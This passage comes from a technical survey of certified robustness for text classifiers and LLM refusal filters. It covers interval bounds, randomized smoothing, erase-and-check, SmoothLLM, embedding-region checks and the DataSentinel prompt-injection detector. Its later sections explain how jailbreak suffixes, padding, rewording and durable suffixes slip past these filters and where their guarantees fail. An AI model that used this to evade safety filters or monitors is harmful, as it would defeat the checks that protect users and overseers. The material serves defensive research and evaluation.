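This bound equals the earlier one plus a term that is never negative, so it can't give tighter certificates for the same network, although the paper claims that it does. Take $F(z) = z^2/2$ for $z$ in [−1, 1], where the slope and the second derivative are both at most 1. Moving from 0 to 1 changes $F$ by 0.5, but the first bound allows a change of 1 and the second allows 1.5. Curvature would help if the first term used the slope at the text instead of the maximum slope. In this example, the slope at 0 is zero, so the bound would be 0.5.

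Penalising curvature could still make a network more robust, even though it doesn't improve the proof. The experiments test this with three attacks that search for word swaps. Both papers describe results as "certified robust accuracy", but the figures in *S-GBT* measure accuracy under attack. The 84.3% that Bouri and Saoud call certified for film reviews matches the later paper's figure for one of those attacks. For the LSTM, Bouri and colleagues compute the curvature bound only at the last word in each reading direction, so the bound does not cover the whole text.

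The comparison has a further problem, because *S-GBT* measures accuracy under attack only on texts that the network labels correctly before the attack. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, which are labelled by topic with ten possible topics, a network with 63.3% accuracy before the attack can therefore score 90.7% under attack. Multiplying the two figures gives an estimate of the share of all texts that the network still labels correctly under attack. The table shows this estimate, in per cent, for the lowest of the three attack results.

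| Texts and network | Slope penalty, reported | Slope penalty, all texts | Both penalties, reported | Both penalties, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, convolutional | 76.3 | 68.8 | 80.3 | 63.8 |
| Reviews, LSTM | 76.8 | 68.8 | 85.6 | 75.7 |
| Questions, convolutional | 66.1 | 48.1 | 88.6 | 56.1 |
| Questions, LSTM | 67.0 | 48.9 | 87.5 | 58.1 |

On this reading, adding the curvature penalty helps in three of the four cases and hurts in one, but this may overstate its benefit. The paper's results for an IBP-trained convolutional network on film reviews are 81.7% on unaltered texts and about 76% under attack. These are close to the 81% and 75.0% reported by Jia and colleagues, who counted reviews misclassified before the attack as failures. If the reported slope-penalty figures were calculated the same way, the first column should be compared with the last, and the curvature penalty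 makes the network worse in all four cases.

The method also depends on the activation function. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and the penalty has nothing to reduce. Bouri and colleagues acknowledge this and use a smooth activation in their convolutional network.

### Depth, attention and transformers

Huang and colleagues used networks with few layers and warned that IBP's bounds would probably loosen in deeper ones. To see how quickly this can happen, suppose one layer turns $a$ and $b$ into $a+b$ and $a-b$, and the next takes half the sum and half the difference of these, which gives back $a$ and $b$. If both start in [−1, 1], the first layer's outputs lie in [−2, 2], and IBP then gives $a$ and $b$ the range [−2, 2] as well. The interval has doubled even though the two layers together change nothing, and after twelve such layers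 it is 64 times too wide.

An LSTM is deep in this sense even with one layer, because it applies the same calculation once for every word. Jia and colleagues suggest that this is why their LSTM did worse than the other models. Certified training still made the bound tight, with the LSTM's certified accuracy within 2 points of its accuracy under attack, but the resulting network was less accurate.

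Attention loosens the bounds further, because IBP bounds each softmax weight separately and ignores that the weights sum to 1. Suppose an attention layer averages 100 words that all have the value 1, with attention scores anywhere in [−1, 1]. The true average is always 1. IBP allows each weight to be between about 0.0014 and 0.069, so it puts the average between 0.14 and 6.9. In a transformer, the attention scores are products of uncertain numbers, which widens the intervals even more.

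Training can overcome this for a small network. Jia and colleagues certified a model with attention on SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change only the second sentence. Certified accuracy was 1.4% after ordinary training and 72.4% after certified training. A simpler model that adds up word vectors reached 72.7%, so attention brought no benefit when the network had to be certifiable.

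BERT-base has twelve blocks, each with an attention layer and further dense layers. Each block also divides values by their spread, so if the interval for that spread comes close to zero, the interval for the result becomes enormous. Lipschitz constants are also difficult to use, because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the text. The product $pq$ changes by 1 for each unit of $p$ when $q = 1$, but by 100 when $q = 100$, so no single constant works unless something limits the size of the inputs. Tokens also make it harder to certify robustness for edit distance, since one changed character can alter several tokens at once.

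Scaling was still a common complaint in 2025 and 2026. Bouri and Saoud attribute IBP's difficulties partly to the amount of computation it needs. But IBP took Jia and colleagues only 5 seconds for 1,000 reviews, which suggests that its loose bounds are the greater problem, at least for small networks. *NLP verification towards a general methodology for certifying robustness* describes research on text as fragmented and often short on practical detail. It also identifies an "embedding gap" between the geometric regions that a verifier checks and the meanings of the sentences those regions are meant to represent. A tighter verifier for transformers would not close this gap, because a proof about a region covers a paraphrase only if the paraphrase's embeddings lie inside that region.

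For large language models, *CluCERT* (2025) certifies robustness using randomised smoothing instead of bounding the network's layers. The certificate covers attacks that change up to a set number of words.

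## What can be proved by voting over randomly altered copies of a text?

Interval bounds become too loose in deep transformers such as BERT. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by ignoring what happens inside the network. A program makes many copies of a text, alters each one at random, for example by hiding most of its words, and runs an ordinary classifier on every copy. The label with the most votes wins. If $f$ is the ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, and $T(x)$ is a randomly altered copy of $x$, the vote share of label $c$ is

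$$p_c(x) = \Pr[f(T(x)) = c].$$

A sender who changes a few words can affect only the copies where those words are still visible. If most copies hide them, most votes stay the same, however badly the base classifier handles the rest. The proof uses only the base classifier's votes, so the classifier's size and design don't matter, and a developer can certify a model that runs on someone else's computer. But the certificate covers only the voting classifier. The base classifier may still be easy to fool when used alone on the whole text.

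### Hiding words

RanMASK, the method that Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, describe, keeps $k$ of a text's $h$ words, chosen at random, and replaces the others with a blank. Suppose the sender changes $d$ words, and the program keeps the same positions in the original and the altered text. If none of the changed words is among those kept, the two copies are identical and get the same vote. The vote share can therefore fall by at most the probability that at least one changed word is kept:

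$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}.$$

With 100 words, 10 kept and 5 changed, the chance that no changed word is kept is

$$\frac{90}{100}\cdot\frac{89}{99}\cdot\frac{88}{98}\cdot\frac{87}{97}\cdot\frac{86}{96} \approx 0.584,$$

so $\Delta$ is 0.416. A label that starts with more than 0.5 + 0.416 = 91.6% of the votes keeps its majority whichever five words the sender changes and whatever the sender puts in their place.

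This bound assumes that every copy with a changed word voted for the correct label before the attack. Some may have voted for another label, in which case the attack can take away fewer votes. Zeng and colleagues prove that the correct label's vote share falls by at most $\beta\Delta$, where $\beta$ is its share among the copies that keep at least one of the changed positions. Because $\beta$ depends on which words the attacker picks, they estimate it by the overall vote share $p$, which lowers the requirement in the example from 91.6% to 0.5/0.584 = 85.7%.

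That estimate can produce a false certificate. Suppose a spam message of 100 words contains five telltale words. The base classifier flags the 41.6% of copies that show at least one of them and 77.7% of the rest, so the vote share for spam is 0.416 + 0.584 × 0.777 = 87.0%, which passes the weaker test. If the sender replaces the five words and every copy that shows a replacement passes as legitimate, the share falls to 45.4% and the message gets through. Zeng and colleagues found the estimate very accurate for randomly chosen positions, but an attacker doesn't choose at random. Their published figures for certified words use the estimate, so they are not strictly proofs, although the difference disappears as the vote approaches unanimity.

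### Deleting words

The masking proof compares texts position by position, so it doesn't cover insertions or deletions. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes each word independently with probability $q$, instead of blanking it, and closes the gaps. Texts of different lengths can then produce the same copy, which lets the proof cover insertions, deletions and substitutions.

Let $\mu$ be the correct label's vote share on the original text. If the sender substitutes $r$ words, all of them disappear from a copy with probability $q^r$, so by the same reasoning as for masking, the share stays at or above $\mu - 1 + q^r$. If the sender inserts $r$ words, the copies that lose all of them look exactly like copies of the original, so the share is at least $q^r\mu$. If the sender deletes $r$ words, copies of the shorter text look like the copies of the original that lost those same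 words, which make up a fraction $q^r$ of the original's copies. Even if all the wrong votes come from that fraction, the wrong share after the attack is at most $(1-\mu)/q^r$.

For mixtures of the three, *RS-Del* compares both texts with their longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in the same order in each. Substitutions turn out to be the worst case, so for two labels the certified edit distance is

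$$r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5-\mu)}{\ln q} \right\rfloor.$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.95$, the fraction is 5.67 and the certified distance is 5. After five edits the correct label still has at least 54.0% of the votes, but after six the bound falls to 48.1%. With the same vote, the formulas for restricted attackers certify the text against more edits, either 6 insertions or 21 deletions.

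*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the proof to more than two labels and applied it to text. Its formula replaces $1.5-\mu$ with $(2+\mu'-\mu)/2$, where $\mu'$ is the runner-up's vote share. If the top label has 80% of the votes and the runner-up 5%, with the rest spread over other labels, the certified distance at $q = 0.9$ is 4. Ignoring the runner-up's share would give a distance of 3.

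When the attacker wants only one kind of error, the vote threshold can change too. A spam filter could flag a message if at least 20% of its copies look like spam, instead of half. The 1.5 in the formula then becomes 1.2, and a spam message with 95% of the votes is certified against 13 edits instead of 5. A lower threshold also makes it easier to flag harmless messages by mistake. In tests of malware detectors, however, *RS-Del* found that moving the threshold raised the median certified distance for malicious files from 137 bytes to as much as 582 without reducing accuracy.

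*CERT-ED* measures these distances in words, so a certificate for two word edits also covers any change to one character. Such a change alters one word, splits a word or joins two, and each of these takes at most two word edits. On AG-News, *CERT-ED* certified at least half the stories at a distance of two words, with 93.3% accuracy on unaltered text. LipsLev certified fewer AG-News stories for even one character edit, but its certificates hold with certainty, unlike those from voting.

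### The vote is an estimate

A 100-word text has $2^{100}$ possible patterns of deletion, too many to count every vote, so the program samples some of the altered copies and computes a lower confidence limit for the correct label's share. If 3,800 of 4,000 copies vote for that label, the 95% limit is about 94.4% and the certified distance is still 5. If 95 of 100 copies vote for it, the limit is 89.8% and the distance falls to 4.

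The confidence level applies to each text separately. At 95%, a developer who certifies 1,000 texts must allow for an average of up to 50 invalid certificates because of lucky samples. Drawing more copies makes a higher confidence level easier to reach. Unlike accuracy under attack, the confidence doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, because the only randomness is in the certifier's own sampling.

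The certificate also applies to the exact vote over all possible altered copies, whereas a filter in use estimates that vote from a new random sample each time. In the example with five edits, the correct label may keep only 54.0% of the exact vote. The majority in a sample of 1,000 copies would then be wrong about once in 200 attempts, and in a sample of 100 about once in five. A sender who can resubmit the same message would soon get it past a filter that samples only 100 copies, even though the message stays within the certified region.

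### Swapping synonyms and moving embeddings

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), the earliest of these methods, protects against an attacker who may replace every word in the text, but only with listed synonyms. Each random copy replaces every word with one drawn from a set of up to 100 related words. If the sets for a word and its synonym overlap by 98%, swapping the two changes the distribution of its replacement by only 2%. For 20 such words, the copies of the original and altered texts overlap by $0.98^{20}$ = 66.8%, so the vote share can fall by at most 33.2 percentage points. Ye and colleagues prove that nobody can improve this bound without knowing more about the base classifier than its votes. The bound in *RS-Del* has no such proof, because the exact worst case is too hard to compute for edit distance.

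Text-CRS, by Zhang and colleagues, treats substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion as movements of embeddings and changes of order, and uses a different kind of random noise for each. For example, it shuffles positions to protect against reordering and sets some embeddings to zero to protect against deletion. It covers the widest list of operations, but its certified radius is a distance in embedding space or a limit on reordering. *CERT-ED* argues that for any text longer than two words, such a certificate doesn't cover even one arbitrary word edit. Text-CRS did not set out to cover that threat model in full, but the objection does mean that its radius can't be compared with CERT-ED's.

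The table compares the four methods, with accuracy in per cent. The first four rows are for film reviews, and the last is an average over several attacks, datasets and models. The RanMASK figures come from the tests in *CERT-ED*. Where two numbers of copies appear, the first is the number used to pick the label and the second is the number used to certify it. Dashes mark figures left out of the comparison.

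| Method | Changes covered | Base model | Unaltered | Certified | Copies per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | Any number of listed synonyms | Convolutional | 88.1 | 81.2 | 5,000 |
| SAFER | Any number of listed synonyms | BERT | – | 87.4 | 5,000 |
| RanMASK | Any replacement of 2 words | RoBERTa | 86.9 | At least 50 | 1,000 + 4,000 |
| CERT-ED | Any 2 word edits | RoBERTa | 88.3 | At least 50 | 1,000 + 4,000 |
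| Text-CRS | Four operations, within its own limits | LSTM and BERT | – | 81.7 | – |

SAFER's numbers are higher because its attacker can only substitute words from a synonym list, but they still improve on interval bounds. On the same lists, Ye and colleagues measured 79.7% certified accuracy for Jia and colleagues' interval-bound method with a convolutional network, and that method could not handle BERT.

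An attacker who may replace any word with any other can change a text's meaning. *RS-Del* gives the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A certificate for one edit to that sentence proves that the classifier gives all three the same label, which must be wrong for at least one of them. The meaning of a short sentence often depends on a single word, but that of a film review seldom does.

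### A wider radius leaves less evidence

Even a unanimous vote ($\mu = 1$) can certify at most $\ln 0.5/\ln q$ edits. This limit is 6 edits when the program deletes 90% of the words, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%. The median certified distances for malware in *RS-Del* are also 6, 13 and 68 bytes at those rates, so at least half the files had reached the limit and a better base classifier could not have raised the median. In *CERT-ED*, the median for spam email at a 90% rate is 6 words, which is also the maximum.

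Deleting more words raises the limit but leaves the base classifier less text to work with. Zeng and colleagues measured both effects for RanMASK on news stories sorted by topic and on SST2, which contains single sentences from film reviews. The table gives the percentage accuracy on unaltered texts and the largest number of changed words certified for at least half the texts.

| Words hidden | News accuracy | News, words certified | Sentence accuracy | Sentences, words certified |
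|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 91.2 | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 | 84.3 | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 | 81.4 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 | 49.6 | None |

A news story about football contains many words that reveal its topic, so a classifier can usually identify the topic from a tenth of the words. But a sentence may be favourable only because it contains "love". If the program hides more than half the words, most copies lack that word and give the classifier no evidence of the sentiment. With 90% of the words hidden, the classifier did no better than guessing at sentiment.

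In SAFER, the size of the replacement sets creates the same trade-off as the masking rate. Sets of 20 words gave 88.5% accuracy on unaltered reviews but only 65.6% certified accuracy, because the replacement sets for synonyms overlapped too little. With sets of 1,000 words, the votes were very stable but many were wrong, and the two figures fell to 67.5% and 65.1%.

Long inputs can lose far more of their content. Malware files are so long that deleting 99.5% of the bytes reduced accuracy only from 98.9% to 96.5%. The median certified distance at that rate was 137 bytes, which is a large number of edits but only 0.06% of the file. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate with the length of the text, so that roughly the same number of words survives in every long text. If that number is 22, a 1,000-word message has a deletion rate of 97.8%, and a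 unanimous vote certifies 31 substitutions, compared with 6 at a fixed rate of 90%. The proof has to account for insertions and deletions that change the text's length and therefore the deletion rate.

*AdaptDel* reports that this raised the average certified distance by more than 50% compared with RanMASK and CERT-ED, while lowering accuracy on unaltered texts by up to two points. It also reports up to 30 orders of magnitude more certified versions for the median text. On the spam and satirical news collections in *CERT-ED*, each extra edit multiplies the number of versions by several million, so 30 orders of magnitude is only about five extra edits.

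The certificate may also be far below the true robustness. Suppose a base classifier flags any copy that contains at least one telltale word, the program deletes 90% of the words, and a message has 30 telltale words. The vote share is $1 - 0.9^{30}$ = 95.8%, which certifies 5 edits. But the vote flags any message with at least seven telltale words, so the sender would have to remove 24 of the 30 to evade it. The formula gives 5 because it must also hold for every other base classifier with the same vote share, including ones much easier to fool.

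### Training on altered copies

A classifier trained on whole texts usually does badly on texts with nine words in ten missing. Developers therefore train the base classifier on randomly altered copies of the training texts, made in the same way as the copies it will vote on. This raises the vote share and therefore the certified distance, but the certificate is valid however the base classifier was trained. BERT and RoBERTa are well suited to masking because they were originally trained to guess hidden words.

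Each step of training on random copies takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training, because the program only draws copies and doesn't have to search, as in adversarial training, for the worst version of each text. Without the vote, this training allows few certificates, as Jia and colleagues showed with data augmentation.

Voting also gives high accuracy under attack, but some of this accuracy is misleading. Under one word-substitution attack on news stories, an undefended RoBERTa had 15.8% accuracy, compared with 22.3% after PGD training on embeddings and 55.1% with RanMASK. RanMASK's accuracy fell to 42.7% when Zeng and colleagues averaged the copies' scores instead of counting their votes. They explain that counting votes can interfere with attacks that choose each swap by its effect on the score. Raina and colleagues found the same weakness in tests of overconfident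 classifiers.

Time limits can inflate the figures too. The tests in *CERT-ED* stopped any attack that ran for ten minutes and counted it as a failure. One attack method ran out of time on every satirical news story, so both voting classifiers kept the accuracy they had on unaltered text.

### Larger language models

The proofs don't limit the size of the base classifier, so the obstacle for large language models is the computation needed to run them thousands of times per text. Deleting words reduces this computation. Copies with 90% of the words missing are a tenth as long, so 5,000 of them contain about as many words as 500 full copies. *CERT-ED* ran about three times as fast as RanMASK. A filter in daily use would also need only the vote, since the larger sample is for computing the certificate.

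Fewer copies may be enough. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) derive scaling laws under which a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual number is enough, with little loss. The deletion formula partly supports this. At $q = 0.9$, a unanimous vote certifies 6 edits with either 4,000 or 400 copies, and 5 edits with 40. With 4 copies, the confidence limit falls below one half and nothing can be certified. Using fewer copies causes a larger loss when the vote is divided.

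Seferis and colleagues also extend smoothing to models that write text or choose actions, by having a second classifier sort each output into a category such as harmful or harmless. The guarantee then depends on an upper limit on that classifier's error rate. *CluCERT* makes its copies by hiding some words at random and replacing them with similar ones, and *RobustMask* (2025) uses masking to certify the ranking of search results. *AdaptDel* has the strongest edit-distance results, but they still come from RoBERTa, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards.

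## Which guarantees exist for refusal filters?

Majority voting protects every label equally, but a refusal filter mainly needs to stop harmful prompts from passing. The filter can therefore check several altered copies of a prompt and block the prompt if any copy looks harmful. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) used this rule in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* to obtain a certificate that covers every short string an attacker might add to a harmful request.

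### Erase-and-check

The erase-and-check method uses an ordinary filter and assumes the attacker appends at most $d$ tokens. It runs the filter on the prompt as received, then deletes $d$ tokens from the end, one at a time, running the filter again after each deletion. If the filter flags any of these versions, erase-and-check blocks the prompt.

Suppose the attacker appends a string $s$ of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request $P$. One of the shortened versions is then exactly $P$, so if the filter flags $P$, erase-and-check blocks the attacked prompt too. For requests drawn from any collection, and for every such $s$,

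$$\Pr[\text{erase-and-check blocks } P \cdot s] \;\geq\; \Pr[\text{the filter flags } P].$$

To apply the proof, a developer only has to measure how often the filter flags unaltered harmful requests. The developer doesn't have to search the $10^{100}$ possible 20-token suffixes or know how the filter works.

Suppose the toy spam filter instead used the average weight per word and flagged any message with an average above 0.5. "Win free cash now" has an average of 0.8, but adding 20 neutral words lowers it to 0.13, so the message passes. Erase-and-check deletes the padding one word at a time and blocks the message when six words remain, because their average is 0.53.

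Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Llama 2, a language model they prompted for a verdict, flagged 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller network they trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test requests. These rates, 92% and 100%, are also the certified accuracies for any value of $d$. By the earlier calculation for tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that DistilBERT misses at most 2.5% of requests drawn in the same way. Without erase-and-check, DistilBERT missed every request to which an attack program had added 20 tokens.

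### What the extra checks cost

The certificate covers only harmful prompts, so a filter that flags everything has a certified accuracy of 100%. Harmless prompts are more likely to be flagged by mistake because they must now pass every check. With $d = 20$ there are 21 checks. If each one wrongly flags a harmless text 1% of the time, independently of the others, the false-alarm rate is $1 - 0.99^{21}$, or about 19%.

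In practice the errors overlap, because neighbouring versions share most of their words. At $d = 20$, erase-and-check let through 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, which was also trained on shortened harmless prompts. But these were easy prompts, written by ChatGPT on subjects such as supply and demand. They averaged about 14 tokens, so deleting 20 usually left nothing. Long prompts on sensitive subjects would be a harder test.

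Better training of the filter can't remove every false alarm from erase-and-check. The method deletes the last word of "Write a guide to hacking prevention" and checks what remains, "Write a guide to hacking". If the filter flags the shorter text, erase-and-check blocks the harmless request. If it doesn't, someone who wants the harmful guide can ask for it without any attack.

The method also works for tokens added elsewhere in the prompt, but the number of checks rises quickly. The table gives the number of checks for a received text of 50 tokens.

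| Where the attacker may add tokens | Most tokens added | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 3 | 20,876 |
| Scattered anywhere | 20 | About $10^{14}$ |

For scattered tokens, the program has to check every version of the prompt with up to $d$ tokens deleted. For a 50-token prompt and $d = 3$, that is 1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,876 versions. Even on the short harmless prompts, DistilBERT took 28 seconds per prompt when Kumar and colleagues allowed for six scattered tokens, compared with 0.3 seconds for one block of up to 30.

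Checking only some of the shortened versions is faster but loses most of the guarantee. When DistilBERT checked a random 30% of them, it still caught over 90% of the requests that one attack program had altered. The proof would support a detection rate of only about 30%, which is the chance that the sample includes the original request. The other catches came from versions that DistilBERT flagged as harmful even though they still had a few added tokens or were missing a few original ones.

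A majority vote over the same versions would also give a weaker certificate. With $d = 20$, it could cover suffixes of at most 10 tokens, because part of a longer suffix would remain in most of the 21 versions. Voting over random deletions is even less suitable for these requests, which average about 16 tokens, because deleting 90% of the tokens leaves only one or two.

Erase-and-check assumes that the original request appears word for word in the prompt. If the attacker rewords it, no deletion can restore it and the certificate does not apply. The proof also treats the attack as a string of added tokens, but a sender submits text, and added characters can change how the original text is tokenized. For example, appending "ew" to "Win free cash" turns the last word into "cashew", and if the program deletes that word as one token, it deletes "cash" too. Deleting characters instead of tokens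 would solve this problem but would require more checks.

### SmoothLLM and the fragile suffix

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that the suffixes found by attack programs tend to stop working when a few of their characters change. It makes $N$ copies of a prompt and replaces a fixed share of the characters in each at random. It then runs the language model on every copy, and a judge program labels each reply harmful or harmless. SmoothLLM returns one of the replies that match the majority label, and a tie counts as harmless.

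Its guarantee rests on an assumption about the attack. A suffix is $k$-unstable if changing $k$ or more of its characters always makes the attack fail, while changing fewer never does. Suppose the prompt has $m$ characters, of which $m_S$ belong to the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes $M$ of the $m$. If we ignore the small chance that a random replacement equals the original character, the probability that a copy gives a harmless reply is

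$$\alpha = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,\,m_S)} \binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\Big/\binom{m}{M}.$$

This is the chance that at least $k$ of the changed characters fall in the suffix. The defence succeeds if at least half the copies give harmless replies, which has probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, 24 changes and $k = 6$, $\alpha$ is 97.8%. With ten copies, the defence would fail less than once in 40 million attempts.

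That figure applies only to suffixes that are 6-unstable. Certificates from random deletion are based on votes that the certifier has counted, and they cover every change within a limit. SmoothLLM's bound instead assumes a property of the suffix, which the attacker chooses. The bound does not cover a suffix that still works after many changes, and the calculation cannot be used to tell whether a particular suffix is of this kind.

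*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that examine prompts, finds that the bound gives no guarantee against attacks that work through the meaning of the whole prompt. If such an attack survives all $M$ changes, then $k$ exceeds $M$, the sum for $\alpha$ has no terms, and the defence's guaranteed success rate is zero. The audit also cautions that another defence's certificates, which follow RanMASK's procedure, apply to classifying reviews and news stories. Its only results for jailbreaks are measured success rates.

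SmoothLLM did much better in tests than this weakness might suggest. Robey, Wong and colleagues report that, without a defence, one suffix attack succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. When SmoothLLM used more than six copies of each request, the attack succeeded on fewer than 1%. An attack adapted to SmoothLLM did no better. SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of an attack that rewords the request on Vicuna and GPT-4.

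The method runs the language model $N$ times for each prompt, and changing characters makes the model's answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on questions about everyday physical tasks fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. When more characters are changed, some models reply that the prompt is a series of unrelated words and symbols, and several common judges wrongly label that reply a successful jailbreak.

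### A weaker assumption and its own difficulty

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested the instability assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models. As more characters were changed, the attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially but never reached zero. One fitted curve for Llama 2 levelled off at 1.3%, and another, where the changed characters were all adjacent, levelled off at 4.3%.

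They therefore assume only that a copy with at least $k$ changes in the suffix gives a harmful reply with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This weaker assumption multiplies the bound on $\alpha$ by $1-\varepsilon$. In their example, $k$ is 6 and $\varepsilon$ is 5%, so $\alpha$ falls from 97.8% to 92.9% for the prompt above. Ten copies then give a guaranteed success rate of 99.998%, and two copies give 99.5%.

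These figures depend on how one estimates $\varepsilon$. The formula applies only if $\varepsilon$ limits the success rate of the particular suffix in the prompt, because all the copies contain altered versions of that suffix. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate $\varepsilon$ from success rates averaged over many attacked prompts. Suppose 5% of suffixes work however many characters change, and the other 95% always fail after six changes. The average success rate after six changes is 5%, and with $\varepsilon$ = 5% the formula gives a defence rate of 99.998%. But the defence would stop only about 95% of the attacks, and extra copies wouldn't help against the rest.

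An attacker who finds one of the durable suffixes can keep using it. The curves that level off above zero are consistent with a few such suffixes, though judging errors could produce the same pattern. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their curves may not apply to other attacks and models.

### Drawing a region around known harmful prompts

Erase-and-check and SmoothLLM treat the classifier as a sealed box. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, look inside it, but only at the last step. A transformer classifier turns a text into a vector $v$ in its last hidden layer, and a final layer then computes the probability that the text is harmful:

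$$f(v) = \sigma(w \cdot v + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The classifier flags the text if $f(v)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Kezins and colleagues run known harmful texts through the classifier, collect their vectors and draw a box around them. They then ask whether the classifier would flag every point in the box.

If coordinate $i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the rule that interval bound propagation uses for a linear layer gives the lowest score, which occurs at a corner of the box:

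$$t_{\min} = b + \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i).$$

Because $\sigma$ is increasing, the whole box is safe if $\sigma(t_{\min}) > \tau$. This result is exact because there is only one layer, and computing it takes one multiplication per coordinate, even for a large model.

Whether the check succeeds can depend on how tightly the box fits the texts. Suppose the classifier flags any text that scores above 0, and the score is the sum of the text's coordinates minus 3. Two harmful texts with the vectors (0, 4) and (4, 0) both score 1, so the classifier flags them. The smallest box around them with sides parallel to the axes runs from 0 to 4 in each direction, and its corner at (0, 0) scores −3. The check therefore fails, although neither text is near that corner. The smallest box turned by 45 degrees is the line segment between the two texts, where every point scores 1, so the check succeeds.

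Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes in this way to fit the data. They also cluster the texts and give each cluster its own box. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on regions built from 10,000 toxic texts. Every arrangement of boxes contained a failing point for all three classifiers at both thresholds they tried, so no classifier received a certificate.

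### Does a failing point mean a harmful text gets through?

A failing point is a vector that may not correspond to any text. The worst corner combines extreme values of many coordinates, and those values may come from different texts. Kezins and colleagues say they cannot turn such a point back into a prompt.

They therefore looked at the 10,000 texts themselves and found some toxic ones that the classifiers had missed. These scored between 0.002 and 0.070, below the classifiers' thresholds of 0.13 to 0.80, so the failures are not limited to regions that contain no real text.

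That check also makes the result for the single box less informative. The box was drawn around all 10,000 vectors, including those of the missed texts, so it was bound to contain failures that ordinary testing had already found. Repeating the worst-corner calculation on boxes drawn only around texts that the classifier flags would show whether it can find failures that testing can't.

Even a successful check would have covered only the final layer, not how the rest of the network turns a text into a vector, so a reworded message might still land outside the box. For Llama-3.1-8B, the single box contained only 23% of toxic texts that Kezins and colleagues had not used to draw it. For GPT-2, it contained 83%, but also many harmless texts. The check would also not cover kinds of harm missing from the collection, because they have no box.

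### Coverage under a fitted distribution

A box gives its emptiest corner as much importance as its centre. As an alternative, Kezins and colleagues fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions (bell curves in many dimensions) to the vectors. The score before $\sigma$ is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so under each Gaussian it follows an ordinary bell curve. If that curve has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the share of it that the classifier flags is

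$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} - \mu}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The coverage is the weighted average of these shares.

The table shows the coverage alongside the classifiers' results on 100 toxic and 100 harmless test texts. The optimal threshold best balances false positives and false negatives on those texts, and the cautious threshold is low enough to flag every toxic text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two thresholds are the same. All figures except the thresholds are percentages.

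| Classifier | Threshold | Coverage | Toxic texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Optimal, 0.37 | 90 | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | Cautious, 0.15 | 98 | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both, 0.80 | 80 | 100 | 3 |
| BERT | Optimal, 0.48 | 55 | 86 | 6 |
| BERT | Cautious, 0.13 | 100 | 100 | 59 |

BERT's coverage rises from 55% to 100% at the cautious threshold, but the classifier then blocks 59 of the 100 harmless texts.

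The coverage figures are exact for the fitted distribution, which may not match real texts. Llama-3.1-8B flagged all 100 toxic test texts but has a coverage of only 80%. One likely reason is that Kezins and colleagues ignored the correlations between the coordinates of its vectors, because there were too many coordinates for a full fit. GPT-2's coverage is higher than the share of toxic texts it flagged, although with 100 texts the difference could be due to chance. Coverage is therefore not a lower bound on the share of toxic texts a classifier catches. It also describes toxic texts as they normally occur, while an attacker would look for texts in the uncovered part of the distribution.

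### A detector trained as a game

Some developers include an attacker in training and base their claims on game theory. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) does this for a filter against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or other text that a language model will read. The detector is a language model that receives a random secret key and an instruction to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. If it fails to repeat the key, it has probably obeyed an instruction in the text, and the filter reports the text as contaminated.

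Liu, Jia and colleagues train the detector to be easily distracted by hidden instructions but not by clean text. If $g$ is the detector, $x$ a clean text and $z$ a contaminated one, their objective is

$$\min_g \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_z \big(-\ell_{\text{key}}(g,z) - \lambda\, \ell_{\text{task}}(z)\big)\Big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{key}}(g,x)\big]\Big\}.$$

The loss $\ell_{\text{key}}$ is small if the detector repeats the key, and $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is small if the application's own model follows the hidden instruction. The attacker wants both to be small, since an attack that evades the detector but has no effect is useless. The detector should have a large $\ell_{\text{key}}$ on contaminated texts and a small $\ell_{\text{key}}$ on clean texts. The weights $\lambda$ and $\beta$ balance these aims.

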